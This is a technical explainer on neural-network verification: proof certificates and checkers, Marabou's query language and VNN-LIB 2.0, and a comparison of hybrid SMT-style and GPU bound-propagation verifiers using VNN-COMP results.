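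The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the entries form a complete tree, in which every split has both branches. For each entry, it then builds a mixed-integer program from the network, the input region, the negated property and the listed phases, and passes the program to Gurobi. If Gurobi finds every program infeasible, the checker certifies the proof.

The verifier doesn't have to record how it closed a state, so it can use any tightening method at full speed, including those that Marabou has to turn off in proof mode. Duong and colleagues added the format to NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. They explain the format using plain branch and bound, without learned clauses or restarts.

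The checker has to do the work that the proof leaves out. An entry may fix only a few phases, and each neuron still undecided adds a 0/1 variable to the mixed-integer program. Gurobi may have to search over these variables. If a verifier settles a query without splitting, the proof has one entry with no phases, and the checker must solve the whole query itself.

APTPchecker reduces this work by fixing stable neurons, and it can check several entries at once. It can also test a parent in the tree before its children and, if the parent's program is infeasible, skip everything below it.

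Duong and colleagues tested APTPchecker on 400 queries about 16 networks, the largest with 3,920 neurons. According to the slides for their paper, the verifiers proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, depending on the configuration, and APTPchecker certified 93.7 per cent of the proofs in one set and 99.4 per cent in the other. The uncertified proofs could still be correct, since solving a large mixed-integer program can exceed any time limit.

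Of the two main verifiers, NeuralSAT produced shorter proofs, with 95 entries on average compared with 230 for α,β-CROWN, but its entries led to more complex programs. The difference may reflect how much NeuralSAT does inside its theory solver. More splitting during the search produces a longer proof with easier entries, which a checker can process in parallel.

On 54 queries that Marabou had proved, the longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with APTPchecker. The slides appear to have the labels for mean and median swapped, since the mean can't be 4 seconds if half the checks took at least 204. With the labels corrected, Marabou's checker has a mean of 204 seconds and a median of 4, and APTPchecker has a mean of 9 and a median of 3. On that reading, APTPchecker is much faster on hard proofs and about as fast on easy ones. It is faster partly because it uses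 Gurobi, whereas Marabou's checker does the arithmetic itself.

### What each checker asks the user to trust

| | Marabou's checker | Imandra checker | APTPchecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf contains | a Farkas certificate | a Farkas certificate | phases only |
| Program that solves the linear programs | the verifier | the verifier | the checker, through Gurobi |
| Arithmetic | floating point | exact | floating point |
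| Formal assurance | none | machine-checked proofs of its main parts | automated analysis to a limited depth |
| Source of proofs | Marabou | Marabou | verifiers that split on neurons |

APTPchecker has only about 800 lines of Python, but the trusted code is much larger because it includes Gurobi. Duong and colleagues state that they trust Gurobi and suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. The mixed-integer programs also need a lower and an upper bound for every undecided neuron. The proof file doesn't contain these bounds, so the checker has to compute them correctly. If a bound is too tight, the program excludes values that the network can produce, and an invalid proof may pass.

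This is a weaker guarantee than an exact check of Farkas certificates, but it is still useful as a second check because Gurobi is unlikely to have the same bug as NeuralSAT's search or GPU code. The two approaches could also be combined. Gurobi could solve an APTP entry and split it further until each part has a Farkas certificate, and an exact checker could then test those certificates.

The experiments use much smaller networks than verifiers can handle. The largest network in the APTP tests has 3,920 neurons and the digit classifier in the minimisation tests has 1,750, while NeuralSAT's 2023 experiments included one with 62,464. This limits what the competition can require for now. Its organisers name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal, and a format that several verifiers can already write would make this requirement easier to introduce.

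### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the query that the checker sees. If a verifier misreads its input file and replaces x5 ≥ 0.05 with x5 ≥ 0.5, its proof can be correct for the altered query without covering inputs that give x5 = 0.1. Such mistakes are a realistic risk. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had neither a well-defined syntax nor a standard parser. Each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

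Preprocessing, which Marabou's 2022 proofs do not cover, can introduce the same kind of error after parsing. APTPchecker avoids this by building its programs from the original network and property, though its own parser must be correct. If the verifier's preprocessing has wrongly ruled out a counterexample, Gurobi should find that the corresponding entry has a solution.

Marabou's proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point and makes rounding errors of its own. *Proof Minimization* notes that verifiers generally assume such an ideal network, and that modelling a specific implementation remains a challenge. Even if an exact proof shows that an output stays below a limit, the deployed network's output could be slightly above it. Users could allow for this by proving a stricter limit, if they know how large the rounding error can be.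 GPUPoly's bounds already allow for these errors.

The competition must handle this difference whenever a tool returns a counterexample. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the query's constraints within a small tolerance. This could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the result against the output constraints.

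A SAT answer still earns full points if the output misses a constraint by no more than 0.0001, but it can't be used to penalize a tool that answered UNSAT. In the running example, the largest possible x5 is −0.5, so the query x5 ≥ −0.49995 is UNSAT. A tool that answers SAT with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 misses the constraint by 0.00005, so neither it nor a tool that correctly answers UNSAT is penalized. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Requiring the same software, ONNX Runtime, makes the results reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not exact either.

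Finally, the property itself may be wrong or incomplete. A checker can't detect that an input region omits a dangerous situation, or that an output condition permits bad advice. Only someone who knows the application can judge whether a property is right, and they can choose only properties that the verifier's input language can express.

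## What properties can a hybrid express?

Most verifiers take a network file and a property file. Marabou can read both, but internally a query is only a list of variables and constraints, and users can write these themselves in Python or C++. Wu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint:

- limits on single variables
- linear equations and inequalities
- piecewise-linear constraints, which become linear once the search has chosen a case
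- other non-linear constraints, such as the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh

ReLU is the usual piecewise-linear constraint, but a disjunction such as "x1 ≤ −0.5 or x5 ≥ 0" is one too, since each alternative is a linear case. The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and max, while version 2.0 supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint. These include rounding and clipping, which can encode quantised networks (networks that compute with integers).

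A linear constraint can involve any variables. In the running example, it could relate the output to an input, as in x5 ≥ 0.5·x1, or compare two hidden neurons. A second network, or a second copy of the same one, adds variables and constraints.

### Searching for loops in a robot controller

A robot controlled by a neural network may repeat the same moves forever without reaching its target. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers used Marabou to search for such loops in a real navigation robot. The query contains one copy of the control network for each of k time steps. Constraints encode how each state and chosen action determine the next state, and another requires the final state to equal the first.

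An invented controller shows the details. A robot turns on the spot until it roughly faces its target, then drives forward. Its state h is the angle to the target, with one turn of the robot as the unit, and h is positive if the target is to the left. The policy computes three scores, and the robot takes the action with the highest:

- left: ReLU(h)
- right: ReLU(−h)
- forward: 0.2

A left turn lowers h by 1 and a right turn raises it by 1. To find a loop of two turns, the query uses three copies of the policy, with states h1, h2 and h3 between −3 and 3:

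1. **Copies.** L1 = ReLU(h1) and R1 = ReLU(−h1), and likewise for h2 and h3.
2. **First transition.** Either L1 is at least R1 and at least 0.2, and h2 = h1 − 1, or R1 is at least L1 and at least 0.2, and h2 = h1 + 1.
3. **Second transition.** The same disjunction links h2 to h3.
4. **Loop.** h3 = h1.

The query leaves out the forward action because it covers only loops in which the robot turns on the spot. The third copy supplies the last state, and its scores can take any values.

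The two disjunctions give four sequences of turns. Two left turns lead to h3 = h1 − 2, which contradicts h3 = h1, and two right turns fail in the same way. A left turn followed by a right turn is possible. The left turn requires h1 ≥ 0.2 and gives h2 = h1 − 1, so the right turn requires 1 − h1 ≥ 0.2, or h1 ≤ 0.8. The answer is therefore SAT, for instance with h1 = 0.5. The state then alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and the robot turns left and right forever.

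Raising the forward score to 0.6 removes this loop. A left turn followed by a right turn would now need both h1 ≥ 0.6 and h1 ≤ 0.4, and the reverse order fails too. But this UNSAT answer covers only loops of two turns, and searching for longer loops needs more copies. The inequalities also allow ties between scores, so if a loop occurs at an exact tie, the user has to check which action the real controller would take.

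For the navigation robot, Marabou can combine the copies into one long network that maps the initial state to the final state. In the invented example, it can do this once the query fixes the sequence of actions. For "left, then right", the equation h2 = h1 − 1 acts as a layer between the first two copies, and network-level tightening can express the second copy's scores in terms of h1. Because the state has few dimensions, Marabou can also divide the region of initial states among processor cores.

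Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found loops in controllers where gradient-based searches found none. Researchers have also observed such loops on the physical robot.

### Schedulers, activation patterns and Vehicle

Decima is a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Researchers used Marabou to check whether users can get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. The standard file format, ONNX, does not easily represent graph neural networks, so the researchers wrote Decima's constraints by hand in Python, and Marabou analyzed the original architecture. It proved that users could not gain this way for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations for some.

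Other queries constrain hidden neurons, for example by fixing which are active and which are inactive. Researchers had observed that some of these activation patterns seem to guarantee a particular prediction. To verify this, Marabou searches for an input that has the pattern but gets a different prediction. In the running example, the pattern "x3 inactive, x4 active" requires only the limits z3 ≤ 0 and z4 ≥ 0. These limits also help the search because they fix phases from the start.

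A query can use one network to define the inputs of another. In one application, an image generator produces versions of a photograph showing different weather, and the property is that a classifier gives all of them the same label. Linear constraints connect the generator's outputs to the classifier's inputs.

Writing such constraints by hand is error-prone, partly because networks usually take rescaled numbers. If distances are rescaled by subtracting 20,000 feet and then dividing by 60,000, a limit of 1,500 feet becomes about −0.308. Vehicle is a specification language that lets users write properties in the application's terms instead. Its documentation page, *Verifying a specification*, describes options for specifications with several networks and for storing the queries that Vehicle compiles from them. Vehicle uses Marabou by default, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Marabou's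 richer and more flexible syntax.

### Finding layers in a list of constraints

Network-level tightening works through a network layer by layer, but a list of constraints has no layers. Marabou therefore tries to infer them. The running example shows how this is possible:

1. Start with the inputs x1 and x2.
2. The equations for z3 and z4 contain no other unknowns, so these sums form the next layer.
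3. The two ReLU constraints then determine x3 and x4.
4. The output equation determines x5.

An extra constraint such as x3 + x4 ≤ 2 does not define a new variable, so it does not belong to any layer. Constraint-level tightening can still use it to narrow the ranges of x3 and x4, and the next network-level pass starts from the narrower ranges. Marabou can also infer feed-forward networks with connections that skip layers, as it did from the handwritten constraints for Decima.

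Some queries have no layered form. Suppose p = ReLU(q) and q = 0.5·p + x, where x is between −2 and −1 and p is at most 1. Since p and q depend on each other, neither can come first. If Marabou can't infer a network from a query, the query is still valid, but Marabou can't use network-level tightening (DeepPoly/CROWN) on it. Its other methods don't need a network. In this example, constraint-level tightening gives q ≤ 0.5·1 − 1 = −0.5, so the neuron is inactive and p is 0.

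### Sigmoid and tanh

Case splits cannot make a sigmoid or tanh linear because their graphs are curves. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises in a similar way from −1 to 1. Marabou 2.0 has a refinement loop for these two functions, based on a technique called incremental linearisation:

1. Replace each curve with linear constraints that contain it.
2. Solve the new query. If the answer is UNSAT, the original query is UNSAT too, because the replacement can only add solutions.
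3. If there is a solution, check it against the real curves. If it fits, the answer is SAT.
4. Otherwise, add constraints that exclude this false solution but keep every point of the curves, and return to step 2.

Suppose y is the sigmoid of z, z is between 0 and 2, and the query is whether y can reach 0.55 + 0.2·z. The verifier might first bound y using the tangent at z = 0, which gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·z, and the sigmoid's maximum over the range, which gives y ≤ 0.881. These constraints allow z = 1.5 and y = 0.87, although the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.818. Adding the tangent at z = 1.5, roughly y ≤ 0.594 + 0.149·z, excludes this solution. Together, the two tangents give y − 0.2·z ≤ 0.547, which is below the required 0.55, so the query is UNSAT.

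A tangent is a valid upper bound here because the sigmoid bends downwards when z is positive. For a tighter lower bound, the loop can use two straight segments that meet on the curve at the false solution's value of z. Which segment applies depends on z, so the search has to handle an extra case split.

Marabou's search is complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints because the number of cases is finite. The number of refinement steps may not be. In the example, the maximum of y − 0.2·z is about 0.5311, at z ≈ 0.96. Proving that the expression stays below 0.5312 would take tangents much closer to that point. If the threshold were equal to the maximum, the query would have one solution, at an irrational z that a solver using fractions or floating-point numbers could approach but never reach. Apart from rounding errors, definite answers are still correct, but some queries may never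 get one.

SMT-style tools no longer have an advantage in supporting curved functions. The developers of α,β-CROWN write in the report by Ladner and colleagues that their verifier supports sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, and can split on general non-linear operations during branch and bound.

### The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

Marabou's flexible interface mattered more when other verifiers relied on VNN-LIB 1.0. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the old format assumed one network with one input and one output, though each could consist of many numbers. It also had no formal definition of what a query means and no way to specify whether a verifier should treat a network's numbers as real or floating-point.

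Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 of the format lacked linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. They may disagree because what the format allowed differed from what tools accepted.

Benchmark designers worked around the limits of the property format by building parts of the property into the network. In LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark about an aircraft taxiing controller, the network's output has to stay close to a linear function of its input. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so the property could refer to both inputs and outputs. In another benchmark, about power grids, the network itself calculates violations of physical limits because the format had no trigonometric functions.

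These workarounds let tools verify more complex properties without a richer input language. Nine tools in the 2026 competition, including NeuralSAT, solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries. But the file they verify differs from the network that an application would run. Roy and colleagues also note that merging copies of a network prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies.

### What version 2.0 added

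Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025.

| New feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Several networks | an encoder and a decoder |
| Networks marked as equal | two copies of one network, to check monotonicity |
| Networks marked as isomorphic | the same structure with different weights, before and after retraining |
| Several inputs and outputs | an image and its metadata as inputs |
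| Access to hidden layers | a limit on an intermediate value |
| Number types | 32-bit floating point, or real numbers |

The robot query fits this format. It declares the policy three times and marks the second and third declarations as equal to the first. The states h1, h2 and h3 are inputs of the query, so the query's assertions can include the transitions and h3 = h1. The language has "and" and "or" but no "not", though a query can express negation by using the opposite comparison. The format can also express queries about activation patterns, because limits on pre-activations can fix the phases of hidden neurons.

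Marking two networks as equal means both use the same model file. A verifier can then reuse bounds, for example by computing them once for two copies with the same input region. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification drastically more efficient, but they give no measurements.

A query that uses a floating-point type is about the network as it runs, including its rounding errors. The type "real" explicitly permits a verifier to ignore those errors, as many verifiers had been doing silently.

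A verifier doesn't have to support the whole language. The standard includes a command-line interface through which a verifier can report its limits, for example that it accepts only one network per query.

### The 2026 benchmarks

Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition, each with 50 queries, existed only in the new format. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, followed by how many counterexamples it found.

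| Tool | Cruise control | Two ACAS Xu networks | Monotonicity of ACAS Xu | Network with several kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 + 16 | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 + 17 | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 + 17 | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | no results |
| CORA | no results | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | no results |
| NNV | 18 + 1 | no results | 0 + 50 | no results |
| n2v | 23 + 16 | no results | no results | no results |

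Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, so their exact properties are unclear. A monotonicity property generally requires that raising an input never lowers the output (or never raises it). The comparison benchmark uses pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, presumably to test how far their outputs can differ.

Only the first two benchmarks test whether tools can prove properties in the new format. In the other two, every query that any tool solved had a counterexample.

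On the 50 cruise-control properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so the tools contradicted each other on at least one property. The competition's rule for counterexamples that miss an output constraint by a tiny amount may explain why none of the tools lost points.

The competition's extended track included these four benchmarks and two others that also had a version in the old format. α,β-CROWN led the track with 600 points, followed by Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. All three use numerical bounds and branch and bound. PyRAT and CORA represent sets of values as zonotopes, each a centre plus multiples of shared error terms that range between −1 and 1. PyRAT's developers say this representation helps their tool handle relations between networks.

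Suppose a verifier has bounded the outputs of two networks as 2 + e1 + 0.1·e2 and 1.5 + e1 + 0.1·e3, where e1, e2 and e3 each lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels the shared term e1, so the difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The first output is therefore always larger, although the two separate ranges overlap.

NeuralSAT entered only the regular track and Marabou did not enter the competition, so these results don't show how well either would do on such queries. NeuralSAT may need only modest changes to handle them, because α,β-CROWN uses the same bounding library and solved all 200 queries.

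Marabou still has an advantage, though a much smaller one. VNN-LIB 2.0 still takes each network as a model file, in practice an ONNX file. Decima was hard to represent in that format. Quantised networks can be too, because common platforms such as PyTorch don't support saving them as standard ONNX files, according to Wu and colleagues. In both cases, Marabou's users can write the constraints directly.

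### Quantifiers and other theories

A query in either format is SAT if a single assignment of values meets all its constraints. Such a query cannot express properties that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every position, there is a steering angle that keeps the robot clear of the wall". A counterexample would be a position from which every steering angle fails. To check for one, the query would need a constraint that covers all angles, but VNN-LIB 2.0 assertions contain no quantifiers.

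If a robot has only a few possible actions, the query can list them. For example, if the robot can only turn left or right, the verifier can look for a position from which both turns fail. The query can't list every steering angle in a continuous range.

General SMT solvers can also combine arithmetic with other theories, such as arrays and strings, but VNN-LIB 2.0 has only number types. With the SMT theory of arrays, a query can refer to the element at an unknown position i. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can refer only to elements at fixed positions, such as the third element of an input. A property about a program that looks up values in a large table and passes them to a network would therefore need a separate encoding of the table.

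In principle, a network verifier could become one of several theory solvers inside a general SMT solver, alongside solvers for arrays or strings. The verifier would have to add and remove constraints as the search moves between cases, and identify which constraints caused each conflict. PICID already supplies such explanations, but to a SAT solver that searches only over the network's phases.

Vehicle separates reasoning about a network from reasoning about the system around it. It can pass the network queries to Marabou and leave the proof about the system to a theorem prover such as Agda. Roy and colleagues mention two proposed extensions to VNN-LIB, network derivatives and a standard format for proof certificates, but neither would add quantifiers or theories.

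## How fast are hybrids compared with GPU bound-propagation verifiers?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and NeuralSAT proved 1,639. Marabou last entered in 2024, when it came third. These results depend on the search algorithm, the hardware and the amount of engineering behind each tool. Breaking the running time into factors helps separate these effects.

### States, time and batch size

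A verifier's search takes a time of roughly

T = N·t / B,

where N is the number of search states it visits, B is the number of states it processes together, and t is the time one such batch takes. On a single processor core, B is 1 and t is the time per state.

Earlier experiments show a tradeoff between the number of search states (N) and the time per state (t). Reluplex needed about 52,000 splits and just under eight hours for 42 ACAS Xu queries, or less than two splits per second. Marabou with DeepSoI was much faster, at about 132 states per second when it split after a single rejection. Allowing four rejections cut the number of states by a factor of 2.3, but each state took 2.6 times as long, so the total time rose slightly.

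Tighter bounds can also improve performance by a wide margin. Bunel and colleagues' reluBaB did better than Planet on ACAS Xu, even though it took over a thousand times as long on each state.

Levels of splits are a convenient unit for such comparisons because each further level of a full search tree doubles the number of states. A method that takes 1,000 times as long per state therefore takes about the same total time if it closes every branch ten levels earlier, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a GPU could bound 4,096 states in the time one core needs for one, that would add another twelve levels, so LP-based tightening on one core would have to save 22 levels to match DeepPoly/CROWN on the GPU. Spreading the LP work over 64 cores would reduce this to 16.

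The possible gain from batching is large, even though real search trees are lopsided and a GPU takes longer to process a full batch than a single state. A full DeepPoly pass over an ACAS Xu network takes about 4.5 million multiplications, so 4,000 passes take 18 billion. A core that does 10 billion per second needs 1.8 seconds. The GPU in the competition's machines can in theory do about 15 trillion per second, so it would need little more than a millisecond. Programs run far below that peak on layers of only 50 neurons, but even a small fraction of it is faster than a single core.

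### Filling the batch

The formula assumes that enough states are waiting. A search starts with one state and each round of splitting doubles the number, so it takes twelve rounds to reach 4,096.

Suppose a query requires searching a full binary tree with twelve levels, or 4,095 states. One core processes the states one by one, while a GPU that can process 4,096 at once needs only twelve rounds, one per level. If learned clauses remove three quarters of the states but leave one branch at its full depth, the core saves about three quarters of its time, but the GPU saves much less because it still needs twelve rounds. Pruning reduces GPU time in proportion to the states removed only when the search is large enough to keep the batches full.

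GPU memory limits the batch size. For NeuralSAT's largest network in 2023, with 62,464 neurons, storing two 4-byte bounds per neuron takes half a megabyte per state. A batch of 4,000 states then needs 2 GB for the bounds, plus memory for any slopes or coefficients, and the competition's newer GPU has 24 GB. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developer of Agate, a new verifier in 2026, writes that he reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large models and did no other benchmark-specific tuning.

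### Why logical search resists batching

A GPU works best when it applies the same operation to many pieces of data. Three parts of an SMT-style search do not fit this pattern.

At any moment, the simplex tableau expresses some variables, called the basis, in terms of the others. After a split, simplex can start from the parent state's basis and may need only a few pivots, but in a batch of 4,000 states, each has its own basis and needs a different number of pivots. Storage is also a problem. In Marabou's encoding, an ACAS Xu network has 605 equations and 910 variables, so a full tableau takes 4.4 MB at eight bytes per entry, and 4,000 take about 18 GB. Solvers save most of this space by storing only the nonzero entries, but each tableau then has a different layout, which makes it harder for a GPU to process them together.

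As a DPLL(T) solver searches and backtracks, it keeps one current state and changes only a few bounds at each step, so consecutive states share almost all their data. A GPU batch contains states from many parts of the search tree, and each needs its own copy of the bounds.

A sequential search can use a clause learned from one conflict to prune the very next state, but a batched search is already processing the other states in the batch, so the clause takes effect a round later at the earliest. Applying clauses also means following chains of implications whose length differs from state to state.

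NeuralSAT originally searched sequentially. In 2023 Duong and colleagues listed parallel search among the techniques they were still adapting, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) notes that NeuralSAT gained it only after that year's contest. The current version avoids backtracking by taking batches of open states from a queue, as VeriStable does. The clauses remain available to later batches and after restarts. NeuralSAT still uses Gurobi on the CPU to solve linear and mixed-integer programs.

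This arrangement gives up a SAT solver's normal search order, but batching more than made up for that in the 2024 experiment, where parallel search alone raised the number of solved queries from 4 to 14.

### The competition record

The annual competition is the broadest comparison of running tools. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100. The organisers have awarded no bonus for speed since 2024, so the score depends on how many queries a tool settles within the time limit, not on how quickly it settles them.

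In 2023 Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that ran without a GPU. The reports for the next two years are Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Together with the 2026 report, they give these places:

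| Year | Tools ranked | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | Best tool on a machine without a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 1st | 3rd | 8th | PyRAT, 2nd |
| 2025 | 7 | 1st | did not enter | 2nd | PyRAT, 3rd |
| 2026 | 13 | 1st | did not enter | 4th | SuperSimple, 9th |

A GPU did not guarantee a good result in the 2024 ranking. The four tools ranked just behind α,β-CROWN all ran on machines without one, while the bottom three, including last-placed NeuralSAT, all had one. NeuralSAT's rank may not reflect the speed of its search, because one wrong answer cancels the points for fifteen right ones. Its developers later reported that the predecessor of their 2025 version solved 2,174 queries on twelve benchmarks from the 2024 competition.

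NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth in 2026, when Vibecheck, a new entrant, took second place and PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT after switching to a machine with a GPU. The drop therefore does not mean that NeuralSAT became slower. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, although the organisers may have carried that entry over by mistake.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, Vibecheck 2,278.6, PyRAT 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5. NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished third if its 94 incorrect results had earned no points instead of penalties. All 94 were on two benchmarks, and the penalties reduced its score on both to zero, although it solved 963 of the 1,080 queries on one of them. The number of properties proved is therefore a better guide to speed than the score.

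### Where NeuralSAT fell behind in 2026

α,β-CROWN proved 343 more properties than NeuralSAT. More than half of the difference comes from three benchmarks: 73 properties about networks for databases and video streaming, 68 about the stability of a flight controller, and 60 about vision transformers. These results depend partly on which layers and properties a tool handles well. NeuralSAT has no results at all on the flight-controller benchmark.

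A comparison on ordinary ReLU networks isolates the effect of the search somewhat better. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered eleven benchmarks. Its developers say it is still under development. It uses published GPU methods for bound propagation, and its description does not mention clause learning. The table shows how many properties each tool proved on those eleven benchmarks.

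| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safenlp) | 418 | 418 | 390 | 278 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 139 | 139 | 100 | 104 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 127 | 125 | 104 | 89 |
| Relusplitter | 96 | 96 | 84 | 58 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 139 | 133 |
| sat_relu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five others | 318 | 318 | 315 | 314 |
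| **Total** | **1,287** | **1,285** | **1,182** | **1,026** |

Here NeuralSAT is 8 per cent behind α,β-CROWN, compared with 17 per cent over the whole regular track. Both tools ran on the same type of machine and use the same bounding library, so the remaining difference must come mostly from their search, their extra tightening methods and the quality of their tuning. NeuralSAT is clearly ahead of Bright overall, but Bright proved slightly more properties on the classifier with 200 classes, which is hard to reconcile with learned clauses giving a large general advantage.

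One of NeuralSAT's developers helped design the Relusplitter benchmark, but NeuralSAT solved 108 of its 120 queries, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons. For example, a neuron whose sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and active, so its output is z. Relusplitter can replace it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which equals z but contains two undecided neurons. A verifier that cannot recover the lost stability has many more phases to search.

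NeuralSAT proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on one new benchmark, but it was faster than Vibecheck on some of the hardest queries. The benchmark consists of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with queries chosen to include some on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of these properties, Vibecheck 22 and NeuralSAT 16. On two of them, NeuralSAT took about 18 seconds and Vibecheck more than 90. On another, NeuralSAT took 86 seconds and Vibecheck 363. NeuralSAT also proved two properties that Vibecheck did not.

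### sat_relu

Logical search is most likely to have an advantage on networks that encode logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the sat_relu benchmark, which has 100 networks that each encode a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half of the formulas are satisfiable.

A network for v variables and c clauses has v inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons (at most 700). When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the query requires it to be at most zero.

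Two neurons per variable are enough for this second condition, as in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof. Splitting on either neuron decides whether the input is below or above ½. Under that condition, the split fixes the input as 0 or 1, like a guess in DPLL.

The results do not show whether hybrids are faster than GPU bound-propagation verifiers. NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each solved all 100 queries, within a limit of about 100 seconds per query. PyRAT proved only 39 of the 50 UNSAT queries, and NNV, a tool that computes sets of reachable values, proved none.

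The formulas were too easy to show which of the four leading tools is best. A modern SAT solver settles a formula with 100 variables almost instantly. Manino also had a different purpose, which was to catch incorrect verifiers using queries with known answers.

NeuralSAT may not have used its logical search on them, since it first tries its mixed-integer shortcut for small networks. α,β-CROWN has a similar option. A more informative test would use larger formulas and switch off both shortcuts. It would also need to report running times, because the number of solved queries can't distinguish between tools that solve them all.

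### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is similarly saturated. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 queries within the 116-second limit. NeuralSAT solved 183, including all 139 UNSAT ones, and missed three counterexamples.

The table shows running times in seconds for four UNSAT queries, after the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, ran on a machine without a GPU.

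| Query number | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.26 | 11.4 | 0.13 |
| 93 | 1.42 | 11.5 | 0.24 |
| 43 | 2.26 | 11.8 | 61.5 |
| 65 | 12.9 | 43.0 | 67.0 |

NeuralSAT took more than forty times as long as α,β-CROWN on query 95, but this ratio is a poor measure of its search speed. It took about 11 seconds even on the easiest UNSAT queries, so most of that time probably goes to a fixed stage before the search, such as failed attacks. When an attack succeeds, NeuralSAT often returns a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second.

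The comparison with nnenum shows that a GPU helps when a query has enough states to fill a batch. Easy queries have too few, so nnenum is faster than α,β-CROWN on them. On query 43, nnenum needs a minute, while α,β-CROWN takes hardly longer than on an easy query.

Much of the progress since Reluplex does not depend on GPUs. Reluplex took almost eight hours on the 42 queries about the "clear of conflict" property, while nnenum's times for the same queries add up to about 17 seconds. Running nnenum on 64 virtual cores explains part of this speedup, but a factor of well over 1,000 also requires better bounds and a better search.

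### Equal cost and unequal conditions

Each team in the competition chooses from machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual cores and no GPU, another has 32 virtual cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and a third has eight cores and an older GPU. A simplex-based tool such as Marabou can use the extra cores, while α,β-CROWN can use the GPU. The results therefore compare tools at the same price, which is useful to anyone renting a machine, but they do not show how the algorithms compare on the same processor.

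Time limits also favour some methods over others. The limit is 20 seconds for the sentence-classifier queries and about 100 seconds for the large image classifiers. As the comparison of DeepSoI with ERAN showed, a short limit puts a verifier that does more work in each state at a disadvantage, even if it would solve more queries in an hour.

Teams also put different amounts of work into tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning to run on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions, so they evidently think tuning affects the results.

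The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, many of which participants propose. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 in the regular track, and these seven account for 265 of the 343 properties by which α,β-CROWN leads NeuralSAT. The total therefore partly reflects which kinds of network each team has worked on. This is not evidence of unfairness, because teams naturally propose problems from their own research and everyone can prepare for them. Marabou's third place in 2024 also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since it entered eleven of that year's 20.

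The score can also give an unproved answer the same credit as one from a verifier that spends time covering every case. SobolBox estimates the output range from sampled inputs, so its developers describe its UNSAT answers as unsound. The organisers still counted 204 of these answers as correct, including 115 on ACAS Xu, because the properties did hold.

Vibecheck is the clearest sign of how much engineering contributes. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. They say it combines established methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that is "maybe new". It reached 97 per cent of the winner's score.

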